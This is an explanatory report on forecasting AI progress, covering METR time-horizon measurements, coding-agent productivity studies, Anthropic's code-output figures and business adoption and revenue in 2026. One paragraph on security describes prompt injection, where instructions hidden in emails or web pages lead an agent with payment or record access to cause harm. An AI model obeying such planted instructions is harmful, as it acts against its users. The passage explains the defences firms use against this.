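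The comparison is indirect because the 26.7 hours comes from Naam's conversion of ECI scores into horizons, not from a METR measurement. Naam also notes that real requests can include tasks that nobody could complete. If 15% of requests were impossible, an agent would have to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If 20% were impossible, it would have to succeed on all the others, and its 80% horizon would be close to zero however capable it was.

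A constant gap of a factor of 33 would delay a forecast by about five doublings, or 20 months at four months each, without changing the rate of progress. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend implies, which is more damaging to the forecasts. Four months of data from one company can't establish a rate, but if the difference persists, METR's doubling time will be a poor guide to progress on ordinary work.

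METR has found similar exponential trends in several other fields, though with horizons of very different lengths, and expects horizons across all valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. A single horizon has little meaning in fields where the time a task takes people hardly predicts whether AI can do it, even if AI is improving there. Nguyen and Fithian point to METR's study of video understanding, where this was the case, and to a later study with a similar result for a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

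### When the test runs out of hard tasks

To locate an agent's 50% point, METR needs tasks that the agent usually fails. If an agent completes nearly all tasks of up to eight hours and 70% of the longer ones, METR has to extend the fitted curve beyond its data, and a few lucky or unlucky results can move the estimate by many hours. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described the Time Horizon 1.1 tasks as nearly saturated only weeks after their release. In May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

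The intervals for Opus 4.6 (5.3 to 66 hours) and Mythos Preview (8.5 to 55 hours) overlap almost completely. Taken alone, the central estimates of 12 and 16 hours would imply a doubling time of nearly five months, but the data are also compatible with a far larger improvement or with none. The lower ends still show that both models can do many tasks that take people most of a day.

Being unable to measure the growth rate harms a forecast more than being unsure of the starting level. If the doubling time could be either three months or seven, a forecast two years ahead can be wrong by a factor of more than 20. The test also becomes less precise just when forecasters most want to know whether progress is accelerating, and a slowdown could go unnoticed for the same reason.

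Forecasters then have to rely on substitutes. They can convert ECI scores into horizons, as Naam did, which assumes that the old link between the two still holds. They can also make assumptions about tasks that don't exist yet. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* does this for a different horizon, which covers answers that a model gives without first writing out its reasoning. Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 tests, too many for a good fit. The analysis therefore added ten imaginary tests, with human times of 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail them completely, so the resulting horizon depends partly on that assumption.

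METR has looked for other ways to test strong models. To assess whether Claude Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate AI research, METR (2026) tested it on five difficult tasks, including a restricted version of a public contest to train a small language model quickly. Such tests can show what a model can do, but five tasks are too few to produce a data point comparable with the earlier trend.

The longer tasks in the update by Kinniment and colleagues make it possible to measure longer horizons, but their human times are again mostly estimates. Timing people becomes impractical as tasks get longer. If the horizon was 40 hours in September 2026, doubling every seven months would bring it to about 180 hours at the end of 2027, or a little over a month of full-time work. Doubling every 3.6 months would bring it to about 720 hours, or 18 working weeks. METR would need to pay for 2,880 hours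 of work to have four people attempt one task of that length, and some of them would probably fail.

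## Coding agents and the speed of software work

METR's time horizon describes what an agent can finish alone. People using agents still produce most software, and how much faster they work also depends on the time they spend giving instructions, waiting and checking results. Forecasters need to know how large this speedup is, but the figures AI companies most often publish measure something else.

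### What a coding agent does

A programmer describes a job, and the agent searches the project's files for the relevant code. It plans a change, edits the files and runs the project's tests. If a test fails, the agent reads the error message, corrects the code and tries again.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) gives an example of a typical small job. A function that splits text into sentences treated "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!" as three sentences because it counted each extra exclamation mark as a new sentence. An agent would find the function, reproduce the mistake, change the rule for repeated punctuation and rerun the tests to check that the function still split ordinary sentences correctly. A developer who expected to need an hour without AI fixed the bug in 24 minutes.

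The tools of early 2025 could already go through this whole cycle, but they needed close supervision. Cursor, a popular code editor with a built-in agent, could search and edit files, run commands and retry after an error. The developers in a study by Becker and colleagues accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most reported making major changes to the AI's code.

By mid-2026, agents were working for much longer without help. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, describes agents that run code themselves and delegate hours of work to other agents. In one case, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little text and access to the computers. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the debugging option that caused the crashes and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, when a person would normally need two or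 three days.

Anthropic also tracks how often Claude completes a job without needing correction from the user. On the most open-ended problems, this success rate rose from 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026. These figures don't come from a controlled comparison between models, because another copy of Claude judged the sessions and the problems staff brought to Claude changed over time.

### Three different measures

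Published figures on AI coding measure the share of code that AI writes, the amount of code per engineer, or the time saved on useful work. One of these can change without the others. Suppose an engineer used to write 100 lines a day by hand, and AI now writes 90% of the code. The daily total could still be 100 lines, with 90 from AI, or it could have grown tenfold to 1,000, with 900 from AI.

Neither figure measures whether the engineer saved time. Explaining the job and checking the result could take as long as typing the code by hand, and the extra 900 lines could be for a tool nobody needed.

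### The 90% prediction

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Claude had written only a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's code until February 2025, when the company released an early version of its coding agent, Claude Code.

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase. This figure is conservative because Anthropic's records miss some of Claude's work, and the code not credited to Claude includes lines that other software generated automatically. Anthropic's leaders have also given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code.

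In *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, Montoro (2026) reports that Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, citing the company's October filing to go public. That month was a year after the latest date in Amodei's forecast, but Anthropic may have passed 90% earlier by the count that includes scripts.

Amodei didn't limit the prediction to Anthropic, and other companies were much further from 90% when the deadline arrived. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told investors in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, and in April 2025 he put the share at well over 30%. Google's figure counts suggestions that engineers accepted, so it can include both autocompleted lines and programs written by agents.

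In February 2026, Claude Code wrote about 4% of public commits (saved sets of changes) on GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software. The figure excludes all other coding agents, but it suggests that Anthropic's experience was far from typical.

### How much code each engineer produces

Anthropic's output of code per engineer stayed flat from 2021 to 2024 and then rose steeply. The figures for the first three quarters below come from Kwa (2026), who uses Anthropic's published chart, and the last comes from the October filing:

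| Quarter | Code per engineer, compared with the level before 2025 |
|---|---|
| October–December 2025 | 2.5× |
| January–March 2026 | 5.8× |
| April–June 2026 | 8× |
| July–September 2026 | more than 45× |

The last increase was at least 5.6-fold in one quarter, after increases of 2.3-fold and 1.4-fold. Better models could explain part of it, but Anthropic may also have changed what it counts. The earlier figures cover merged lines, while the filing refers to "contributions". Montoro points out that the filing doesn't define a contribution, which could be a line, an edit or a whole set of changes, and doesn't show how much of the code was used without human corrections.

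The filing's two figures are also hard to reconcile. If both count lines of code and Claude's share is exactly 90%, the other 10% is 4.5 times what an engineer produced per day in 2024. Engineers who mostly direct and review Claude's work are very unlikely to be typing more than before. For the rest to be no larger than the 2024 output, Claude's share would have to be at least 97.8%. Either the share is well above 90%, much of the remaining code is also machine-made, or the figures count different things.

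More lines of code need not mean more useful software. Anthropic itself thinks the 8× figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. GitHub activity has also risen sharply, from about one billion commits in 2025 to 275 million a week by mid-2026, a rate of 14 billion a year. The world's output of useful software is unlikely to have grown 14-fold as well.

Some of the new code does work that people would never have done by hand. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years, which Anthropic would hardly have paid for. In an earlier survey of Anthropic staff, tasks that would not otherwise have been done made up 27% of the work done with Claude's help.

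### Patches that pass the tests

Code that works can still be unfit to use. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, gives an agent a real bug report from an open-source project, whose code anyone can read and improve. The agent writes a patch, a proposed change to the code, which succeeds if it passes automatic tests. In a real project, the patch would also need approval from a maintainer, one of the people who decide which changes to accept.

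In March 2026 METR (2026) published a study in which four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches. The patches came from five models, the oldest from mid-2024 and the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

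METR divided the approval rate for AI patches by this 68%, so a rate of 34% counted as 50%. Even with this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the automatic tests. On average, the models' success rate as judged by maintainers was 24 percentage points lower than their benchmark score.

Some rejected patches were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke different parts of the program or failed to fix the reported bug. The success rate also seemed to rise 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly by the maintainers' standard, but this difference largely disappeared when METR looked only at models that had been the best of their time.

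The study is less discouraging than its headline figure, because the agents had one attempt each and could not respond to a review, as human developers normally can. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the style problems. Newer models may also write better code. According to Anthropic, many of its staff thought Claude's code was still worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by June 2026, though not all agreed. But someone who counts every passed test as a finished job will overestimate the time an agent saves, because a person may still have to repair the patch or send it back.

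### METR's randomised trial

The best-known attempt to measure time saved is the experiment that Becker and colleagues ran at METR between February and June 2025. They recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to open-source projects and paid them $150 an hour. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average and had made about 1,500 commits each. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had high standards for new contributions.

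Each developer listed real bugs to fix and features to add, then estimated how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. Because the developers had defined the tasks beforehand, AI could not make them look more productive by splitting a job into smaller pieces or producing longer code for the same result. The developers completed 246 tasks, which averaged two hours each. AI was allowed on 136 and forbidden on 110.

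When AI was allowed, the developers could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best coding models then available. Nearly everyone expected them to save time:

| | Change in time when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | −39% |
| Forecast by 54 machine learning experts | −38% |
| Forecast by the developers before each task | −24% |
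| Estimate by the developers after the study | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

The tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39% longer. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the tasks done with AI were slightly harder by the developers' own forecasts, and the researchers corrected for this to get the 19% estimate.

Screen recordings show that when developers used AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. They spent more of it writing prompts, waiting for answers, checking the AI's work and doing nothing visible on the screen. Checking and cleaning up the AI's output took 9% of their time, and waiting took 4%.

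Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations of the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, they knew their projects extremely well, and the projects were large and complex. The AI was also unreliable and lacked unwritten knowledge about how each project worked. Inexperience with the tools seems a weaker explanation, because the 44% of developers who had used Cursor before were slowed down about as much as the rest, and developers showed no clear improvement over their first 30 to 50 hours of use.

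The trial also shows that measuring only lines of code can make slower work look much more productive. With AI, developers wrote 47% more lines for each hour they had expected a task to take, but the tasks took longer to finish.

These results apply to experts working on familiar, mature software with the tools of early 2025. Becker and colleagues thought large gains were quite possible in small new projects or unfamiliar code, and expected better models to help even experts.

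### Why the follow-up became unreliable

METR (2026) started a second experiment in August 2025, with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the original group. The developers completed more than 800 tasks. AI reduced the time per task by an estimated 18% for the returning developers, with an interval from 38% less time to 9% more. For the new developers, the estimated reduction was 4%, with an interval from 15% less time to 9% more.

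An 18% reduction in time is a coding uplift of 1 ÷ 0.82, or about 1.2×, and a 4% reduction is an uplift of about 1.04×. By the same calculation, the slowdown in the first trial was an uplift of 0.84×. The intervals for both newer estimates include zero effect.

METR believes the true gain was probably larger, because the study was missing the developers and tasks that AI would have helped most. Some developers had become so used to agents that they refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One reported avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours by hand.

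An experiment can miss a large speedup if developers leave out the tasks where AI helps most. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and a ninth that takes 20 hours by hand but two with AI. All nine take 36 hours without AI and 18 with it, an uplift of 2. If the developer leaves out the ninth task, the experiment shows no effect.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to give up AI. Some didn't finish the tasks on which AI was forbidden, and one finished none of them. Others worked on something else while an agent was running and found it hard to report how long each task had taken. METR notes that only a minority of developers and tasks seem to be missing, which limits the error, but the missing developers included the heaviest users of AI.

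In its progress report for that winter, METR concluded that recent models did speed developers up meaningfully, but that this kind of trial could no longer measure the effect reliably. It is considering shorter and better-paid experiments, fixed tasks, and analysis of records from real coding sessions. The estimates of 1.04× and 1.2× are therefore best read as rough lower limits on the speedup from late-2025 tools. They provide little information about developers who use several agents at once, and none about the much stronger models of late 2026.

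### What Anthropic's staff report

Anthropic's employees report far larger gains. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, calculate from the company's surveys that reported coding uplift rose from 1.25× to 4× in seven months. The 4× comes from a March 2026 poll in which 130 research staff estimated how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Limiting the question to those projects should exclude optional extras like the 800 fixes. By November the figure had reached about 12×, according to informal reports from staff who use Anthropic's internal models. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that a researcher with a 10× uplift would do ten days of work in a day, which is more than a team of ten people would usually add.

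The known problem with such reports is that people are poor judges of the time AI saves them. In METR's first trial, the developers still believed afterwards that AI had cut their time by 20%, which is an uplift of 1.25×. The measured uplift was 0.84×, so they overestimated it by a factor of about 1.5. Applying the same factor to the reports from Anthropic gives:

| Reported uplift | Uplift if staff overestimate as much as METR's developers did |
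|---|---|
| 1.25× | 0.84× |
| 4× | 2.7× |
| 12× | 8.1× |

The correction is only an illustration, since 16 open-source developers in early 2025 are a poor guide to how accurately Anthropic's staff judge much better tools a year later. The staff's error could be smaller because they have more experience, or larger because those who no longer write code by hand have to compare their work with an increasingly distant memory of doing so. Anthropic expects the true uplift in March to have been somewhat below 4×, and notes that many respondents may not have thought carefully about such biases.

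METR had already criticised another Anthropic survey, which the company used in February 2026 to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research. METR objected that the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse and the framing was poor. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but based on other evidence.

Lifland and colleagues accept that employees probably exaggerate, but argue that the rise in reported uplift is still informative unless the exaggeration has also grown. This is reasonable for the overall rise, because if staff always overestimated by the same factor, true uplift still grew 3.2-fold between the surveys. The argument works less well for uplift minus 1, the quantity they extrapolate. This grew twelvefold in the reported figures, from 0.25 to 3, but in the corrected figures it starts below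 zero and so has no doubling time. A small error in the first survey can therefore greatly change the measured growth rate.

In August 2026, Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of about 2× at the leading AI companies. He considered METR's 1.04× roughly a lower limit and the staff surveys too high.

### When coding is only part of the job

Even an accurate figure for coding uplift would not show how much more an engineer gets done overall. Engineers also plan, discuss, review and wait for experiments. If AI speeds up only the coding, and every piece of work needs the same mix of coding and other tasks as before, then

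total speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ *s*),

where *p* is the share of time that coding used to take and *s* is how many times faster it has become. Engineers know this relationship as Amdahl's law. It gives the following results:

| Share of time spent coding | Coding 2× as fast | Coding 4× as fast | Coding 10× as fast | Coding takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.14× | 1.23× | 1.29× | 1.33× |
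| 50% | 1.33× | 1.6× | 1.8× | 2× |
| 80% | 1.7× | 2.5× | 3.6× | 5× |

Faster coding can at most double the overall speed of an engineer who spends half their time coding. Coding at 4× the usual speed achieves most of that gain, making the engineer 1.6× as fast overall, and speeding up coding beyond 10× adds at most another 10%.

The same arithmetic helps check the staff reports. If total output rose 4×, the work that AI doesn't speed up took at most a quarter of the old working week. If it rose 12×, that work took at most a twelfth, or a little over three hours of a 40-hour week. So staff who report 12× must be getting AI help with almost everything they do, unless they have changed the kind of work they do or are overestimating.

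Anthropic ran into such a bottleneck when the amount of code grew and human review limited how quickly the company could use it. It responded by having Claude read every proposed change first. When Anthropic tested this reviewer on old code, it found that Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. AI can thus partly relieve the bottleneck, but human reviewers still have many bugs to find.

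### From lines of code to useful output

If research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, an engineer who used to spend half their time coding could at most double their code output. Anthropic's engineers produced eight times as much code by spring 2026. Kwa concludes that the proportions can't be fixed and that researchers must be finding worthwhile uses for the extra code. Alternatively, much of the extra code may add little to the research.

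Kwa's simplest model assumes that output depends on code and other work in the following way:

output = code^*β* × other work^(1−*β*)

Here *β* is the share of time that coding took before AI. If coding took half the time and the amount of other work hasn't changed, eight times as much code multiplies output by √8, or about 2.83. Kwa calls this multiplier researcher uplift. An uplift of 2.83 is as useful as every researcher doing everything 2.83 times as fast. AI progress would speed up by less, because research also needs computing power for experiments.

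The result could depend on how easily extra code can replace other work, for example when a researcher builds a quick test instead of thinking a problem through. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, *σ*. A value of zero means fixed proportions, and higher values mean easier replacement. Kwa's more general model uses two equations:

*U* = (*β* × *g*^(*σ*−1) + 1 − *β*)^(1/(*σ*−1))

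*M* = *g*^*σ* ÷ *U*^(*σ*−1)

*U* is researcher uplift, *g* is how much faster coding has become, and *M* is the increase in the amount of code. Anthropic publishes only *M*, but the equations give *U* and *g* for any assumed *σ*.

At *M* = 8, the choice of *σ* hardly affects researcher uplift, which is 2.75× at *σ* = 0.5 and 2.91× at *σ* = 2. If code is a poor substitute for other work (*σ* = 0.5), researchers must be coding 23 times as fast, but they spend only 17% of their time on it. If code is a good substitute (*σ* = 2), they code 4.8 times as fast and spend 83% of their time on it.

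This agreement is a coincidence of the number 8, as Kwa explains, and it disappears when the same equations are applied to the 45× in Anthropic's later filing:

| Elasticity of substitution | Researcher uplift at 8× code | Researcher uplift at 45× code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.75× | 3.7× |
| 1 | 2.83× | 6.7× |
| 2 | 2.91× | 12.2× |

The filing is therefore compatible with the 12× that staff report, but also with a figure less than a third as large. The lowest value would require coding to be about 550 times as fast as before, which is hard to believe. All the figures in the table assume that a line of code is worth as much as it was before AI.

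Kwa doubts that assumption because AI probably helps most with low-stakes code, where mistakes do little harm. Allowing for this lowers the uplift at 8× to between 2.3× and 2.7×. AI also tends to write more lines to do the same thing. In METR's first trial, the ten developers with usable data wrote an estimated 1.83 times as many lines when they could use AI, with an interval from 1.22 to 2.57. If Anthropic's code were padded to the same degree, uplift would fall to about 2×.

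Some of the code is also barely useful. Kwa's colleagues at METR have used AI to diagram all the dependencies between a project's tasks, and to redo a project's entire statistical analysis for a single check. People may build such things because AI has made it easy or fun. If Anthropic's code were 1.5 times as wordy as before and half of it added nothing, the eightfold increase would shrink to 2.7-fold, and uplift in the simplest model would be only 1.6×.

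There are also reasons to think the speedup is larger. Kwa's figures leave out any help AI gives with work other than coding. If AI made that work 1.3 times as fast, the simplest estimate would rise from 2.8× to 3.2×. Padding also probably doesn't explain most of the recent growth in output, because AI was already writing most of the code when output was 2.5 times the old level, and Kwa's impression is that newer models aren't much wordier. Kwa's overall estimate for spring 2026 is about 2.5×. This is below the 4× that staff reported in March, but close to the 2.7× that results from correcting their answers for the error in METR's trial.

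The most useful missing figure for the autumn is the share of their time that Anthropic's engineers spend coding. In Kwa's model, with 45 times as much code, an uplift of 3.7× would mean they now spend about 4% of their time coding, while an uplift of 12.2× would mean about 96%.

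## The spread of AI agents through business

The evidence on coding speed comes from a few hundred programmers, many of them employees of an AI company. Sales figures and business surveys cover far more people, most of whom have nothing to gain from making AI look capable.

### Why forecasters watch sales

Customers who keep paying have tried the product on real work, including messy jobs that benchmarks leave out, and found it worth the price. Revenue also helps pay for the next round of chips. AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports that Anthropic has committed $895.4 billion to computing and infrastructure, with $70 billion due within 12 months.

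In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) brought forward their dates for automated coding mainly because of METR's time horizons, but they thought the growing use of coding agents might be an even bigger change. By August, Lifland and colleagues were using revenue in one of their three methods for dating the Automated Coder milestone.

Sales can also overstate lasting demand. A company that charges less than its costs attracts customers who would leave at the full price. Businesses also pay for trials that they later drop. In a 2025 survey by S&P Global Market Intelligence, 42% of companies had abandoned most of their AI projects, up from 17% a year earlier. Surveys of adoption can overstate use, because a firm can count as a user when one employee drafts emails with a chatbot.

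OpenAI's accounts give some idea of how much low prices matter. TechnoEdge's *OpenAI、四半期売上高が初の100億ドル突破、年換算500億ドルに。企業向けAIが牽引* (2026) puts the company's operating loss for the third quarter of 2026 at about $10.9 billion, on revenue of about $10 billion. OpenAI therefore spent roughly $2.10 for every dollar of revenue. Much of that spending was on research and training, so the loss doesn't prove that OpenAI serves customers below cost.

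Anthropic came much closer to breaking even. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17 billion. The loss included $2 billion in non-cash charges for a scheme that matches employees' donations. Subsidised prices are therefore a weak explanation for Anthropic's growth.

### Revenue at Anthropic and OpenAI

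AI companies usually publish annualised revenue, which is typically the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12. Anthropic's rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion in May 2026, according to company announcements collected by Willison (2026). It was more than $65 billion in July, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's Revenue Run Rate Tops $65 Billion Ahead Of Expected IPO*, and $81 billion as of October 31, according to a company filing cited in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026).

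OpenAI was ahead of Anthropic in annualised revenue at the start of the year but fell behind in the spring, as Neowin's *Anthropic's revenue run-rate surges to $30B, surpassing OpenAI* reported in April. The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue barely changed between the end of September and the end of November.

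| Date | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | about $9 billion | |
| Early April 2026 | over $30 billion | about $24 billion |
| May 2026 | over $47 billion | |
| End of July 2026 | over $65 billion | |
| End of September 2026 | | about $50 billion |
| End of October 2026 | about $81 billion | |
| End of November 2026 | | $50 billion |

The two columns are not strictly comparable because the companies calculate revenue differently, and the choice of method can change the figures a great deal. Blake (2026), in *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B*, reports that OpenAI's annualised figure fell from about $70 billion to $50 billion partly because of a different accounting treatment.

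Quarterly revenue is a more reliable measure because it doesn't assume that one month was typical. Sacra's *Anthropic* lists revenue of $4.7 billion for Anthropic's first quarter of 2026, $11.6 billion for the second and $17.0 billion for the third. Growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. OpenAI's revenue grew at about the same pace in the third quarter, rising by nearly 50%, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*.

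Anthropic's annualised revenue grew ninefold in the first ten months of 2026, doubling about every 3.2 months. Between the end of July and the end of October it grew by only a quarter, a doubling time of more than nine months. Even at that slower pace, annualised revenue would reach about $94 billion by the end of December, above the $90 billion needed to continue Anthropic's record of tenfold growth each year.

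Another year of tenfold growth would bring Anthropic's annualised revenue to about $900 billion in 2027, while growth at the pace from August to October would bring it to about $225 billion.

Price cuts and contractual discounts explain a little of the slowdown. They reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, and without them revenue would have grown by about 52%. Use therefore grew somewhat faster than sales. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blames the slowdown on unpopular models and stronger competition, mentions a possible summer lull, and expects growth to pick up in the fourth quarter.

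OpenAI's pause is harder to explain. *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아* (박, 2026), a Korean summary of the Journal's report, says annualised revenue in November was about 20% below the company's internal forecast. The Journal's sources blamed a disappointing launch of GPT-6.2. The model had been available for only a few weeks by the end of November, so it can't explain a weak October. Its launch does show that sales follow test scores only loosely, since GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

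A long pause would weaken the loop in which AI companies spend their revenue on computing power. OpenAI has reportedly committed about $750 billion to computing by the end of the decade. With revenue of $50 billion a year, it would have to raise most of that money from investors and lenders, although it had more than $130 billion in cash.

### Coding agents and their customers

Claude Code's annualised revenue passed $2.5 billion in early February 2026, nine months after its general release. The coding agent directly brought in about 18% of Anthropic's annualised total of $14 billion. In its funding announcement that month, the company also reported that weekly Claude Code users had doubled since 1 January and that businesses accounted for over half of the product's revenue. OpenAI reported in February that more than a million developers had used its rival agent, Codex, in the previous month.

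The best public measure of what these agents produce is the share of GitHub commits that carry an agent's name. Claude Code's share was 4% in February 2026, twice what it was a month earlier. This measure excludes private code and gives a one-word correction the same weight as a new program.

Businesses provided more than half of OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, a level the company had not expected to reach until the end of the year. Blake credits coding agents, a new model and ChatGPT Work, a product for office tasks. Sales to businesses doubled from the previous quarter. If those sales made up half of the quarter's $10 billion in revenue, they contributed about three quarters of its growth.

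Anthropic gets most of its revenue from a small number of customers. Sacra reports that about 11,900 customers brought in 74% of the company's recent revenue, and that the five largest alone paid about a quarter. Use of Claude is less concentrated than these figures suggest, because software companies build the model into products for their own customers. But Anthropic's revenue growth still depends on decisions at a few firms, which could switch to another supplier or negotiate lower prices.

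### Adoption in the wider economy

The US Census Bureau surveys a representative sample of firms about AI every two weeks. Its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that the share using AI stayed between 17% and 20% from mid-December 2025 to early May 2026. Anthropic's annualised revenue grew fivefold over almost the same period. Nearly all of this growth must therefore have come from heavier use, from customers abroad or from firms that already used AI.

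Part of any increase in reported AI use after November 2025 comes from a change in the survey question. Until then, the survey asked whether firms used AI in "producing goods or services". It now asks about any business function, including tasks such as marketing or accounts (Federal Reserve, 2026). Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, reports that the share of firms using AI grew by 68% in the year to September 2025, before the change.

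Different ways of counting also give different levels of adoption:

| Measure | Share using AI | Date |
|---|---|---|
| US firms, any business function | 18% | November 2025 – January 2026 |
| The same firms, weighted by employment | 32% | November 2025 – January 2026 |
| Individuals using generative AI for work | about 41% | November 2025 |
| Firms with at least 250 employees | 37% | up to May 2026 |
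| Firms in the information sector | 39.7% | up to May 2026 |
| Firms in finance and insurance | 33.9% | up to May 2026 |

The first two rows come from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, and the third from Allen. Weighting by employment raises the share because large firms are more likely to use AI. The figure for individuals may be higher because some people use AI at work without their employer reporting it, but that survey also had different respondents and a different question. The last three rows come from the Census Bureau's review, which found no meaningful change among firms with fewer than 20 workers.

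US firms did not expect a sudden jump in AI use. Between 20% and 23% planned to use AI within six months. Such plans were accurate in the first half of 2025, when about 9% of firms expected to use AI and a similar share were using it by the end of June. If the latest plans were as accurate, more than three quarters of firms were still not using AI in late 2026.

These figures don't distinguish firms that use chatbots from firms that let agents complete jobs. In McKinsey's *The State of AI in 2025*, based on a mid-2025 survey that included questions about agents, 88% of respondents worked for organisations that regularly used AI in at least one function, but only 23% worked for organisations that were expanding their use of agents anywhere. In any single function, such as IT or marketing, the share expanding their use of agents was at most 10%. Many respondents worked for very large companies,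 so the shares among all firms were probably much lower.

Usage records show more delegation than McKinsey's survey does. The Anthropic Economic Index classifies samples of Claude use. Its September 2025 report found that in 77% of the business use it examined, the customer handed over a task instead of working through it with the model. The sample covered customers whose software sends requests to Claude, which makes delegation likely. A delegated task can be as small as summarising a document, so the 77% doesn't measure how often agents complete long jobs.

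### The workforce agents of 2025

In January 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in the essay *Reflections* that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. This was roughly right at a few software companies such as Anthropic, where agents had sharply raised code output by late 2025. It was too early for the rest of the economy, since fewer than one firm in five used AI of any kind at the end of the year.

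Agents were already capable of much more than most firms used them for. One reason is that errors accumulate over a long job. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time, and can't correct its mistakes, completes a 20-step job only 36% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds 82% of the time. A firm may therefore see little benefit from an improving agent for some time and then find it useful for many jobs at once.

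Programming suits agents unusually well because the material is already on a computer, automatic tests catch many errors, and a developer can undo a bad change. An agent that handles insurance claims, by contrast, may need information from several old systems and a colleague's memory, and a wrong payment may go unnoticed for months. Connecting the agent to those systems takes time and specialist staff, which helps explain why small firms have been slower to adopt AI.

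Access also creates security risks. An agent that reads emails or web pages may encounter instructions that an attacker has hidden in them. If it can also send money or open customer records, following those instructions could do serious harm. Firms often respond by limiting what an agent may do or by requiring a person to approve each important action, but both measures reduce the time the agent saves. Some also refuse to let a supplier keep their data. Mowshowitz lists data retention among the problems that Anthropic's Fable models faced in the third quarter.

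The need to review an agent's work limits the gains from using it, even when the agent works well. Someone has to check the result, as maintainers did with the AI-written patches they rejected, and in medicine or law that person may be legally responsible for it. Checking a contract can take nearly as long as drafting it. Firms can check a sample of the work instead of all of it, but only after they have learned how often the agent fails and how much its mistakes cost.

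A shortage of computing power may also have held back use. Anthropic relied on expensive short-term contracts for extra capacity in the third quarter, which helped reduce its adjusted operating margin from 19% to 15%. Until it gets cheaper capacity, its cost per request rises as it serves more customers.

### Productivity in the third quarter of 2026

If agents were already doing a large share of the economy's work, output per hour should be rising unusually fast. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports the government's first estimate that productivity in nonfarm businesses rose at an annual rate of 3.6%, or about 0.9% during the quarter. Manufacturing productivity rose at an annual rate of only 0.3%.

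One strong quarter of productivity growth is poor evidence of an AI boom. The third-quarter figure was about two and a half times the first estimate for the second quarter, which Newsroom America reported in August as just 1.4%, and AI's usefulness did not grow that much in three months. Year-over-year growth is steadier. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reports growth of 2.1% from the third quarter of 2025 to the third quarter of 2026, which is at the low end of the range for the past two years.

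These figures rule out the idea that AI has already added several percentage points a year to US productivity growth, unless something else reduced growth by a similar amount, but the people who use AI most could still have made large gains. Anthropic and OpenAI together had revenue of about $27 billion in the third quarter, about a third of 1% of the roughly $8 trillion the US economy produced. Even if all of that revenue had come from US businesses, and every dollar spent had saved two dollars' worth of labour, productivity would have been about 0.7% higher than without AI. A gain of that size, built up over several years, would be very hard to distinguish from ordinary variation.

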